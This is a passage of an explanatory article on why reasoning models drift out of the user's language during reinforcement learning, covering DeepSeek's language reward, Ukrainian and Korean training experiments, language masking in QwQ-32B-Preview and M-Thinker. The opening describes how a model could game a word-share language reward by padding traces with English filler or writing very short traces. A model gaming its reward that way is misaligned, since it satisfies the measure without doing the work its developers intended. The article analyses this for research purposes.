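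Because the reward is a ratio, a model can also raise it without changing the foreign passage. A trace with 70 English words and 30 Chinese ones scores 0.70, and adding 200 words of English filler raises that to 0.90. Writing very little also works, since a trace of only ten English words gets a perfect score. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) guarded against such short traces by requiring a minimum length in one version of its language reward. Other developers replaced the ratio with a yes-or-no check, as in *Think Natively* (2025), but a model can game that too.

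Then there is the matter of what counts as a word. DeepSeek's formula doesn't settle it, and the choice can change the reward a great deal. Written Chinese has no spaces between words. Take a trace with 60 English words and a passage of 40 Chinese characters:

- If the software splits text only at spaces, it may treat the whole Chinese passage as one word, which gives 60/61, or 0.98.
- If it divides the passage into, say, 25 Chinese words, the share is 60/85, or 0.71.
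- If it counts every character as a word, the share is 60/100, or 0.60.

Formulas raise the same problem. A trace with 400 English words and 100 mathematical expressions scores 1.00 if the software removes the expressions first, but 0.80 if it counts them as words outside the target language. Under the second rule, a model could increase its reward by writing less mathematics, or by describing in words what a formula would show more clearly.

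Code is harder still to classify by language, because most programming languages borrow their keywords from English. If the software counts those keywords, a short program in the trace raises the reward on an English question and lowers it on a Chinese one. Training on many Chinese programming questions would then discourage the model from drafting code in its traces. This might explain why DeepSeek's test model did worse at programming with the reward but little or no worse at mathematics. DeepSeek doesn't explain the drop, which could also be noise.

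### Questions in a third language

DeepSeek acknowledges that the reward did not solve the problem for every user. R1 is optimised for Chinese and English, and it may reason and even respond in English when someone asks a question in another language. DeepSeek again names the base model's training text as a possible cause. That text is mostly Chinese and English, so the model may get better results when it reasons in those languages. The company left the problem to future updates.

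The formula works for any target language in principle, but GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally. If all 16 traces for a Thai question are in English, each has a language reward close to zero, and subtracting the group mean removes it, so the model gets no signal that Thai would have been better. One Thai trace in the group would create a difference, but R1 may rarely produce one. A model trained mainly on Chinese and English questions would also have had few chances to be rewarded for writing in Thai.

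*When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with questions in 11 languages and found that it reasoned in the language of the question only 46.3% of the time on AIME and 42.3% on GPQA. On AIME, the traces in the wrong language were all in English or Chinese. This is indirect evidence about R1, because DeepSeek made the smaller model by supervised fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples and did not train it with the language reward. The result does show that those samples did not reliably teach a model to reason in the user's language when that language was neither English nor Chinese.

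The same study found that prompts steering the smaller R1 models towards the user's language raised the share of traces in that language to well above 90% at every model size, but the models then answered fewer questions correctly. Larger models lost less accuracy, but they still lost some. A language reward may involve a similar tradeoff. In languages with little training text, the loss can be much larger than the slight coding loss in DeepSeek's test, as it was for a Llama model trained on Ukrainian arithmetic.

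## Llama trained on Ukrainian arithmetic: what the reward preserved and what it cost

The Llama experiment comes from the 2025 study that introduced the term "cross-lingual collapse". The researchers used GRPO to train OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion). They took the training problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in English, and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They then scored the translations with a second model, redid the weak ones and checked that the translations kept every number.

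Accuracy and the target word ratio were tracked during training. The ratio is the share of words in a trace, excluding formulas, that belong to the target language.

### Higher accuracy without Ukrainian

Before training, Llama-3.2-3B solved 53.8% of the Ukrainian test problems, and 97.9% of the words in its traces were Ukrainian. After training with a reward for correct answers only, it solved 70.9%, but the share of Ukrainian words had fallen to 0.3%. On a Ukrainian translation of MATH500, a harder set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 47.6% and the share of Ukrainian words fell from 78.3% to 5.6%.

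The model's accuracy on the English versions of the GSM8K problems rose only from 80.2% to 80.8%, so most of the 17-point gain on Ukrainian questions seems to have come from applying skills the model already had in English.

A check on a larger, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model supports this reading. Before training on Chinese problems, it solved 35.8% of the test problems in English but not in Chinese. Training cut that share to 9.9%, while the Chinese word ratio dropped to 0.3%. Of the problems the trained model solved in Chinese, it also solved 95.7% in English.

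The table shows the three small models' GSM8K accuracy after training and their target word ratio, both as percentages. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, is in brackets.

| Model | Chinese accuracy | Chinese words | Korean accuracy | Korean words | Ukrainian accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 59.8 (+34.3) | 0.3 | 46.5 (+39.9) | 14.3 | 45.2 (+37.8) | 0.3 |
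| Llama 3.2 | 69.4 (+7.4) | 94.1 | 61.3 (+14.5) | 82.4 | 70.9 (+17.1) | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 63.4 (+1.3) | 92.9 | 42.2 (+3.5) | 94.3 | 39.7 (+4.9) | 99.3 |

The models that stopped using the target language improved the most. After training, Llama did better on Ukrainian questions than on Korean or Chinese ones, presumably because it no longer reasoned in Ukrainian. Qwen kept to Ukrainian almost perfectly but solved only 39.7% of the problems, compared with 75.4% in English.

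The researchers conclude that drift is worst in languages with little training text. That holds for Llama, but OLMo 2 drifted out of Chinese as completely as out of Ukrainian, so the base model matters at least as much as the language. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 switched from both Chinese and Korean to English, whereas the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 90% of its words in the target language for each.

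### Why a reward for correct answers favours English

The reward in these runs did not depend on language, but GRPO reinforces every part of a correct trace, including its language. Suppose the model writes 16 traces for a Ukrainian question. Fourteen are in Ukrainian, and seven of those are correct. The other two are in English, and both are correct because the model learned much more of its mathematics from English text. Each correct trace has an advantage of 0.88 and each wrong one −1.13, so the English traces average 0.88 and the Ukrainian ones −0.13. The update therefore favours opening words that set the language to English, and the next group of traces will tend to contain more English.

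A simplified model shows how this feeds on itself. Let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons in English, and let $q_E$ and $q_U$ be its chances of a correct answer in English and in Ukrainian. The expected reward is $p\,q_E + (1-p)\,q_U$. If training adjusts the log-odds of choosing English, and we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the push towards English is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(q_E - q_U)$$

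When the share of traces in English, $p$, is only 1%, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01. At 50% it is 0.25, so the same accuracy gap drives the drift toward English about 25 times as strongly. Drift should therefore start slowly and then speed up, which is roughly what the researchers saw. The target word ratio rose briefly, then the traces switched abruptly to English as accuracy jumped.

The formula also suggests why Qwen kept its Ukrainian despite a 39-point gap between its English and Ukrainian accuracy before training. If a model almost never starts its answer to a Ukrainian question in English, $p$ is close to zero and the gap has little effect. The study does not show directly that this was the reason. But Llama kept most of its Ukrainian when the researchers sampled less randomly during its training, which made rare openings less likely. This is good evidence that drift depends on English appearing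 in the samples.

### Harder problems and the loss of Korean

Qwen 2.5 also kept writing in Korean when trained on GSM8K alone. When the researchers then added harder problems from SimpleRL-Zoo, the Korean word ratio fell from 94.0% to 14.5% on GSM8K and from 86.5% to 2.1% on MATH500. Accuracy on the Korean version of MATH500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%, but on GSM8K it rose only from 43.1% to 47.5%.

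The scores before training don't clearly support the explanation that English helps more on harder problems. Qwen scored about 35 points higher in English than in Korean on GSM8K, and about 28 points higher on MATH500. When working in Korean, it used less Korean on MATH500 (92.6% of its words) than on GSM8K (96.7%). If it also used less Korean on the added problems, GRPO had more English to reinforce from the start. Adding harder problems also increased the amount and variety of training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

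The pattern held only weakly outside mathematics. On the Korean part of Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score was 31.5% without a language-consistency reward and 31.0% with one. The model that had drifted into English scored 33.4%. None of these models did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the half-point difference is too small to count as harm from the reward.

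### What it took to keep Llama in Ukrainian

The main remedy was a language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's, but with half the weight:

$$r_{\text{total}}(y) = r_{\text{correct}}(y) + 0.5 \times \text{TargetWR}(y)$$

Here $y$ is one output, $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the reward for a correct answer and TargetWR is the target word ratio. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct trace in Ukrainian earns 1.5, a correct trace in English 1.0 and a wrong trace in Ukrainian 0.5. In the simplified model, the push towards English becomes $p(1-p)(q_E - q_U - 0.5)$. Training now makes English more likely only on questions where switching to it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. Llama's average gap before training was about 26 percentage points, so training should favour Ukrainian on most questions.

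The researchers tried several alternatives on the same Ukrainian problems. One was a threshold reward, a flat bonus of 0.5 for any trace with at least half its words in Ukrainian. Another was to discard traces that were at least half English and sample replacements before computing advantages. They also tried lowering the sampling temperature or lowering top-p, a setting that limits each choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. A final run mixed the Ukrainian problems with Korean, Chinese and English ones.

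| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K (%) | Ukrainian words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 97.9 |
| Correctness reward only | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Word-share reward | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| Threshold reward | 62.1 | 85.0 |
| Discarding English traces | 63.8 | 88.0 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Top-p 0.6 | 63.5 | 80.6 |
| Four languages | 63.5 | 79.6 |

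The word-share reward lowered accuracy by 8.4 points compared with letting the model drift, which is about half the gain from training. But the drifted model is no use to someone who needs the reasoning in Ukrainian, so the fairer comparison is with the model before training, and accuracy rose 8.7 points from there. Some of that rise may not reflect better reasoning in Ukrainian, since 16.4% of the words were still English. But even if all those words were in traces written entirely in English, and those traces were as accurate as the drifted model's, they would explain only about 3 of the 8.7 points.

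Much of the remaining English may have been harmless. In traces that kept the target language, the researchers mostly found English in labels such as "Step 1", technical terms and abbreviations. A Ukrainian reader could probably follow such a trace, although the study did not test this with readers.

A reward based on a count of words and one based on a single verdict on the trace gave nearly the same accuracy here, 62.5% and 62.1%. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so gaps of a point or two between remedies could easily be due to chance. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), however, argues that a language reward needs careful design and that it may matter whether the reward is applied to tokens or to whole sequences.

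Keeping the language lowered accuracy much more on the harder test, the Ukrainian MATH500. The runs with less random sampling scored between 35.8% and 37.4%, hardly better than the untrained model's 35.6%, and the four-language run scored slightly below it, at 33.2%. When trained on only Ukrainian and Korean problems, Llama still stopped using Ukrainian entirely.

Supervised fine-tuning was the most reliable way to keep the model writing in Korean, but it led to a lower mathematics score than GRPO. The researchers translated worked solutions into Korean and trained Qwen 2.5 to imitate them. With the harder problems included, the model kept 94.5% of its words in Korean on MATH500 and scored 30.9%, while the GRPO model that had drifted from Korean on the same problems scored 46.7%. In a different test, the researchers gave a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 further GRPO training on Korean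 arithmetic, and its Korean word ratio fell steeply. Its earlier fine-tuning on long reasoning traces did not prevent this drift, but those traces were not specifically Korean, so the result does not rule out that a Korean cold start could help.

The researchers suggest replacing the fixed weight of 0.5 with one that rises when the target word ratio starts to drop and falls again once the language is stable. This might avoid some loss of accuracy, but it would not remove the gap between the model's English and its Ukrainian.

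### Changing the language without reinforcement learning

Training with a language reward changes many things about a model over thousands of samples. *When Models Reason in Your Language* changed the reasoning language more directly, in models that had already learned to reason. Its benchmark has 370 questions in 11 languages, drawn from AIME 2024 and 2025, the science test GPQA, and the multilingual school arithmetic set MGSM. The researchers tested four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two from the Skywork-OR1 family.

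The steering prompts mentioned earlier combined a plain instruction with an opening sentence for the trace. That sentence is a statement, in the target language, that the model will think in that language, and the model continues from there. The table gives accuracy with the plain instruction alone and with the opening sentence added, averaged over the 11 languages.

| Model | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) | MGSM (%) |
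|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter distilled model lost a third of its AIME accuracy but nothing on school arithmetic. Skywork-OR1 32B, the strongest model, lost the most percentage points on AIME.

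The language of the reasoning seems to be the main cause of the lower accuracy. The 32B distilled model was consistently more accurate when it reasoned in English, even on questions in other languages, and especially with the inserted sentence. If inserting a sentence were the main problem, asking for English that way should have hurt accuracy too.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 7B distilled model on 100 or 250 mathematics problems in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, using DeepSeek-R1 traces translated by GPT-4o mini. With 100 Thai examples, the share of AIME traces in Thai rose from 29.1% to 99.6%, but accuracy fell from 18.6% to 4.6%. In Telugu, accuracy fell from 24.3% to 0.2%. More examples improved AIME accuracy only a little, to 8.0% with 250 examples in Thai.

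Results again differed on school arithmetic. After fine-tuning on 250 Thai examples, accuracy on MGSM was 45.5%, close to the original 47.9%, and 98.3% of traces were in Thai. In Telugu, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 7.8% even on these simple problems. A few hundred examples can evidently change the language a model writes in, but they can't give it mathematical skill it lacks in that language. The fine-tuning data may have contributed to the loss of accuracy, since the study relied on machine translation throughout.

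### Does the cost come from the remedy?

In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) separated two skills that a single accuracy score combines, understanding a question in a given language and reasoning in that language. They gave models questions in nine languages and had them reason either in English or in the language of the question. Reasoning in English mainly tests whether the model understands the question. Comparing the two conditions shows how much the model loses by reasoning in the question's language.

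Models of every size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did about as well on Chinese and French AIME questions as on English ones when they reasoned in English, so understanding those questions was rarely the problem. Reasoning in the question's own language cut the 32B model's accuracy by 28.8% on average across the nine languages. In Swahili, Telugu and Marathi, models had trouble understanding the questions as well as reasoning in the language, and their accuracy when they reasoned in those languages was close to zero at every size.

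The same language requirement lowered accuracy by very different amounts depending on the base model's pretraining. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on the same 20,000 English reasoning traces and tested them on MATH-500. When reasoning in the nine other languages, Qwen2.5-7B kept on average 35.8% of its English accuracy, while Qwen3-8B, pretrained on more text and far more languages, kept 65.6%. Weak reasoning skill in the target language explains this difference better than a fixed penalty for leaving English, although the long reasoning examples used to fine-tune all of these models were only in English.

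If the accuracy loss comes mainly from missing skill, practice should reduce it. *GRPO Beyond English* tested this by training models for 500 steps on automatically generated puzzles and mathematics problems in 11 languages. One version of the reward favoured English traces, and the other favoured traces in the question's language. On languages seen in training, the English version scored an average of 2.8 points higher, ranging from 1.3 to 4.1 across five models. The advantage was largest for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and much smaller for French, Chinese, Japanese and German.

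These gaps are far smaller than Llama's 8.4 points or the losses from prompting. The design of the reward may explain part of Llama's larger loss. *GRPO Beyond English* gave a trace its language bonus only if the answer was correct. The researchers adopted this rule, along with other safeguards, after early runs in some languages had collapsed or overfitted to the format reward. In the Ukrainian experiment, a wrong answer could still earn 0.5 for its language. However, no experiment has compared the two rules on the same Ukrainian problems.

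The study also left out the hardest cases. It used a native-language reward only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were in that language, and the comparison excluded the eight of 50 training set-ups in which one of the two rewards failed to control the language. Including those eight reduced the English advantage to 2.4 points, so excluding them did not hide a larger gap. But averages can conceal bad results for particular pairs of model and language. Gemma 3 1B was worse at easy mathematics after being trained to reason in Swahili than before, while the version trained on Swahili questions with English reasoning improved. Each set-up also had only one training run.

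Training on questions in another language can help even when reasoning in that language does not. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning worked better on non-English problems than on English ones, and lists inconsistency in the reasoning language as one possible reason. According to *GRPO Beyond English*, the same paper found drops of up to 10 points when a reward required reasoning in Chinese or German, although the paper combined this reward with prompts that forced the language.

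### English and Chinese questions

When questions are in English, the pressure that drove Llama out of Ukrainian helps keep the reasoning in the user's language. Models usually reason best in English, so rewarding correct answers and rewarding consistent language mostly encourage the same behaviour. A language reward should then reduce performance only slightly, as in DeepSeek's own test, unless the occasional foreign passage helps the model to reason.

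The effect of a language reward is harder to predict for Chinese. Llama and Qwen kept more than 90% of their words in Chinese on GSM8K without one, so it would have had little to correct. OLMo 2 switched almost completely to English, and a reward that kept it in Chinese might have eliminated much of its 34-point gain.

Pretraining on a lot of Chinese text does not guarantee good long reasoning in Chinese, either. After the English fine-tuning by Barua and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved 96.0% of the Chinese MATH-500 questions when it reasoned in English but 70.6% when it reasoned in Chinese. The equivalent loss for French was only about 5 points. Additional pretraining can even lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is Qwen2.5-7B trained on more than a trillion further tokens, mainly mathematical text in English and Chinese, yet its accuracy when reasoning in Chinese was 39.8%, compared with 76.2% for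 Qwen2.5-7B.

Those models had been trained on long reasoning only in English. The small gap for Chinese in *GRPO Beyond English* suggests that reinforcement learning in Chinese could recover much of the loss, at least on problems like the paper's puzzles. A developer who adds a Chinese language reward to a model that hasn't been trained on long reasoning in Chinese should expect a larger loss at first, especially on hard mathematics.

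## QwQ-32B-Preview: what happens when language mixing is blocked

Llama lost accuracy when it was restricted to Ukrainian, a language it reasoned badly in. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, solves almost as many MATH500 problems in Chinese as in English, but its traces for Chinese questions usually include some English. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania blocked this mixing and measured the model's accuracy.

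### Counting the switches

The researchers gave several models the 500 MATH500 problems in English and in a Chinese translation that GPT-4o drafted and people corrected. Their program first removes text that belongs to neither language, such as formulas, digits, function names like "sin" and the letters that label a triangle. It then labels the remaining text as Chinese characters or Latin letters and records a switch wherever one follows the other.

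The table shows the results for Chinese questions. The last column gives the share of all tokens that were in English.

| Model | Problems with a switch (%) | Switches per problem | English tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base model) | 14.8 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4 | 7.22 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2 | 6.20 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
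| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1 | 4.39 | 0.38 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.2 | 1.94 | 0.24 |

English questions produced almost no mixing. QwQ-32B-Preview switched in 0.6% of them, and R1 and R1-Zero in none.

The researchers attribute the language mixing to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Ordinary chat models such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct learn from mostly single-language examples and from human ratings, which would explain their low rates of mixing. The newer QwQ-32B mixes languages on far fewer problems than the preview, and the researchers suspect that Qwen added some constraint on language.

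R1-Zero fits this account poorly. After pretraining, it was trained only with reinforcement learning, with no reward for staying in one language. Yet it switched languages in fewer problems than the Qwen base model, which had no reinforcement learning. The researchers call their claim preliminary because the models they compared also differ in other ways.

They found more direct evidence in successive checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1 that had further GRPO training. At the start, 25% of its responses to English problems mixed languages, and by step 1,800 all of them did. Up to step 800, mixed responses also scored higher than single-language ones, so GRPO would have reinforced them. By step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher, 0.611 to 0.555. However, every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests about 64 responses per checkpoint, and only nine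 of those at step 1,200 would have been in a single language.

### R1-Zero and R1

R1 switched languages in 27.1% of the Chinese problems and R1-Zero in only 10.9%, even though R1 had both of DeepSeek's remedies and R1-Zero had neither. This is the opposite of what DeepSeek reported. The Pennsylvania researchers suggest that greedy decoding may explain the difference. They used each model's most likely token at every step, whereas DeepSeek normally sampled with some randomness. If an English word was often R1-Zero's second most likely token, greedy decoding would have kept it out of the output.

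The order reverses for the share of tokens in English, which was 0.82% for R1-Zero and 0.38% for R1. The other columns suggest that this is because R1-Zero's English came in much longer stretches. Its mixed responses averaged only about two switches each, while R1's averaged about 16, with roughly five tokens of English at a time. Some of R1-Zero's English may not have been counted as switching, since a trace entirely in English contains no switch. Four such traces among the 500 would account for nearly all of the 0.82%.

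Someone who reads only Chinese would probably have less trouble with a few stray English words in a quarter of the traces than with an occasional trace entirely in English. DeepSeek's language reward would also give R1 a higher score. But about 99.6% of R1's tokens were already in Chinese, so removing the rest could have raised its reward by at most about 0.004.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* used a third measure, which identifies the language of each line. This measure usually misses a single English word in a Chinese line. The researchers still found that R1 mixed languages, mainly when the questions were in French or Hindi. Because these measures differ, anyone comparing two models' "mixing rates" needs to know whether each rate counts problems, switches, tokens or lines.

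### Four patterns of switching

The Pennsylvania researchers read QwQ-32B-Preview's responses and found four main patterns:

- The model uses a short English word where Chinese is longer or vaguer. An example is 因为除法会undefined ("because the division becomes undefined"). "Undefined" is a single token, while the Chinese 无意义 takes two and can also mean "meaningless" in the everyday sense.
- It uses an English technical term, as in "Cauchy 方程" ("Cauchy equation").
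- It falls back on a stock English expression, such as "wait a minute" before a check or "Final Answer" above the result.
- It gets stuck and moves into English altogether. One Chinese passage turns into "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product" and continues in English from there.

The first pattern was the most common, but the researchers don't give a count for each.

Most Chinese readers could handle the technical terms and stock expressions. They can look up "Cauchy", and they can follow the reasoning without understanding "Final Answer". A word like "undefined" matters more because it can be the result of a step.

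The complete switch into English is the most troubling kind of language mixing for readers, because it happens when the model detects a possible error or gets stuck, which is when someone checking the work most needs to follow the trace. The switch also seems to help little, since the researchers note that the model often fails to solve the problem afterward.

A reward based on the share of words in the target language suits this ranking fairly well, because a long English passage lowers the reward more than a single term does. A strict check that fails a trace for any foreign word would penalize "Cauchy" as much as a page of English.

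### Masking one language

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. To block mixing on Chinese questions, the researchers set the probability of English tokens to zero, so the model could not generate them. Their program also tracked brackets so it could treat the Latin letters in formulas separately from English words.

In the division example, the unconstrained model writes "undefined" and begins its next sentence in English with "given point is". Under the mask, it writes 无意义 and continues in Chinese with "in this problem". Blocking one word can therefore change much more of the trace than the word itself.

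The mask lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the Chinese MATH500 problems from 90.6% to 85.0%, a net loss of 28 problems. The researchers compared the results problem by problem and obtained p = 0.0017, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the mask had no effect. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so a response without English words should be the same with or without the mask. The entire loss would then come from the 77.4% of problems where the model had mixed languages, and accuracy on those would have dropped by about 7 percentage points.

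The researchers conclude that English was helping the model to reason. Another possibility is that the mask disrupted the model's reasoning by forcing it to write sentences it otherwise would not have, and the researchers acknowledge that such a hard constraint may itself reduce performance.

A second test makes it less likely that disruption is the whole explanation. The researchers applied the same mask to 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the gaokao, China's college entrance examination. The model had mixed languages in 63% of these, but its accuracy rose when it had to stay in Chinese. The researchers suggest that the model handles such problems better in Chinese because they appear mostly in Chinese in its pretraining text, and that it still switches to English because switching usually helps. The model scored 87.7% on the Chinese versions and 84.3% on English translations, a difference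 of only four problems.

### Predicting which switches help

Since mixing languages helped on one set of problems and hurt on the other, the researchers tried to tell good language switches from bad ones. They took points where the model had switched or had been close to switching, and had it complete the solution both with and without the switch.

Of the 2,144 switches in the held-out MATH500 test data, 1,699 (about four in five) made no difference to whether the answer was right. Another 241 turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 204 did the reverse.

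Even these figures may overstate the importance of language, because changing one word in any language can alter the rest of a long solution. The researchers don't describe a control that replaced one Chinese word with another at the same point, which would have shown how often this happens by chance.

They used the results to train a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations at a possible switch and predicts whether switching will help, harm or make no difference. As the model wrote, they blocked switches that the probe predicted would harm and forced some that it predicted would help. Compared with letting the model write freely, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the gaokao problems.

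These gains are small given how few problems were tested. The researchers tested on about a fifth of the problems at a time, so each gaokao test had around 24 problems, and the average gain was less than one problem. A probe trained on gaokao problems gained 3.00 points on MATH500, more than the probe trained on MATH500 itself, which also suggests considerable noise. On AIME, the best gain was 3.33 points, or one problem out of 30.

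Banning English raised accuracy on the gaokao problems, but about two-thirds of the probe's interventions there encouraged English. If the probe's gain on these problems is real, it would mean the model benefits from some English but switches at the wrong moments.

### Evidence that mixing hurts

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 English knights-and-knaves logic puzzles, in which the solver works out from the characters' statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. Responses containing certain words from other languages generally earned lower rewards for their answers than responses without them. The researchers concluded that language mixing significantly reduces reasoning ability and called for a language-consistency penalty.

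Puzzle difficulty could explain this correlation. If the model mixes languages more on hard puzzles, mixed responses will be wrong more often even if the foreign words do no harm. Another result from the same analysis shows why such comparisons are weak evidence of cause. Responses with the word "re-evaluate" scored much higher than those without it, while responses with "reevaluate" scored lower. The hyphen is unlikely to have improved the reasoning, and Xie and colleagues note that the unhyphenated form almost never appeared.

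Chinese words also became more frequent as training went on, although all the training data was in English. If they consistently made correct answers less likely, the reward should have discouraged them. Responses grew about fourfold during training, which may account for some of the increase. The researchers found the increase puzzling and suggested investigating whether switching languages helps the model's internal reasoning.

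*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* is a better comparison because the researchers intervened, as the Pennsylvania group did. They used similar puzzles in six languages and allowed only certain scripts in the trace, masking all others, but left the final answer unconstrained. The table gives the average accuracy of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Japanese uses Han characters alongside its own scripts, so its "own script" column includes both.

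| Question language | No mask (%) | Own script only (%) | Latin only (%) | Han only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |

Restricting Chinese traces to Chinese characters lowered accuracy by one point here, compared with 5.6 points for QwQ-32B-Preview. The 70-billion-parameter model gained two points. One likely reason is that these models had less mixing to block. On Chinese MATH500, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B switched languages in 21.2% of problems. If blocking lowered its accuracy on those problems by 7 points, as it did for QwQ-32B-Preview, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.5 points. The tasks also differ, since a knights-and-knaves puzzle needs little technical vocabulary and a model therefore loses less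 when it can't write "polynomial long division" in English.

The effect of blocking language mixing depends heavily on the language pair. For Hindi, accuracy fell from 35% to 5% when the trace was restricted to Hindi's own script, but rose to 59% when it was restricted to Latin script. The models were evidently much worse at reasoning in Hindi, as other models were in Telugu and Swahili. These results are weak evidence about whether a few English terms help in an otherwise Chinese trace.

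The script mask also can't reliably separate languages that share an alphabet. A model that answers a French question can reason entirely in English without using a forbidden character, so the French row doesn't show whether mixing French and English helps.

### Which kind of mixing

In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied the form that language mixing takes. They analysed 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them to questions in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. After adjustment for question difficulty and the models' overall ability, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when English dominated the trace as when the question's language did.

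Among traces that mixed languages, correct answers were associated with an even balance between the languages and with switches that used words of the right meaning. Wrong answers were associated with frequent switching and, weakly, with switching that a language model rated as more fluent. In an earlier part of the study, traces for Burmese questions scored high on fluency but lower on accuracy of meaning, so a mixed trace can evidently read smoothly while using the wrong words.

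An even balance with few switches means long passages in each language. If that form of mixing does help, it conflicts with the goal of readable traces, because a reader who knows only one of the languages misses whole passages instead of occasional words. But these are again associations, and the questions were mostly in languages the models handled poorly, so a long passage in English may only show that the model had switched to its stronger language.

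### Blocking at decoding time and training

None of these experiments measures how a language-consistency reward would affect QwQ-32B-Preview's performance. The mask blocks a word just as the model is about to use it, and the model was not trained to reason without that word. A reward acts over thousands of updates, during which the model can learn to express the same step in Chinese. The loss from training could therefore be smaller than 5.6 points. DeepSeek's small test model, which was trained with such a reward, lost only a little on programming and showed no clear loss on mathematics.

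Training could also do more harm in some cases, because it changes the model's weights and so affects everything it writes. A mask doesn't change the weights, and a developer can switch it off for users who don't mind mixed traces. A mask also guarantees that the trace stays in the chosen script, while a reward only makes that more likely.

The effects of supervised fine-tuning are less predictable. Lin and Jurgens fine-tuned their models on about a million tokens per language of reasoning traces in English, in the question's language or in a mixture. This produced almost no significant change in the language-switching patterns they had linked to accuracy. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, fine-tuning on 100 translated examples was enough to move nearly all of a model's AIME traces into Thai. The two studies used different models, languages and measures, so their results don't directly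 conflict.

Training Lin and Jurgens's models on plain translation into English, without reasoning traces, had the broadest effect on how the models switched languages. They switched less often and chose more accurate words when they did. Their accuracy also rose by 1.7 points in the four languages with the least training data. Translation practice may have helped because, as the researchers had noticed, models often switch languages to translate part of the question.

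## M-Thinker: near-perfect consistency and how the check can be gamed

Most of the models described so far lost accuracy when they had to reason in the language of the question. M-Thinker is the strongest case that developers can avoid this loss. Researchers from Beijing Jiaotong University and Tencent introduced it in October 2025 in *Think Natively*, which later appeared at ACL 2026. They report that their 7-billion-parameter model kept to the question's language in about 98% of its responses and answered more questions correctly than before training. Two later studies examined traces from smaller or retrained versions in more detail and found far more language mixing.

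### A strict check and an English reference

A free program called langdetect checks the trace and the answer separately. The language reward is 0 if langdetect detects only the question's language in both, and −1 otherwise.

A second reward is meant to transfer the model's skill in English to other languages. For each training question, the researchers keep a correct trace that the model wrote for the English version. A judge, DeepSeek-V3, lists the key intermediate results in that trace, such as equations and important values. It then calculates the share of these results that have a mathematical equivalent in the new trace, and this share is the alignment reward, $R_{\text{align}}$. Because the judge compares results rather than wording, a Thai trace doesn't have to read like a translation from English.

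The full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format or language check fails} \\ R_{\text{accuracy}} \times (1 + R_{\text{align}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{accuracy}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer in the right language therefore earns between 1 and 2, and a wrong answer in the right language earns 0. A correct answer in the wrong language earns −1, which is worse than being wrong. Under DeepSeek's word-share reward, those last two outputs would tie.

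The researchers compared this with a softer reward modelled on Mistral's, which gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. In the simplified model used above for Llama's drift from Ukrainian, the soft reward favours English whenever switching to it raises accuracy by more than about 11 percentage points. The strict rule never favours English, however much switching raises accuracy, because any trace that the detector recognises as English earns −1.

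### Two rounds of training

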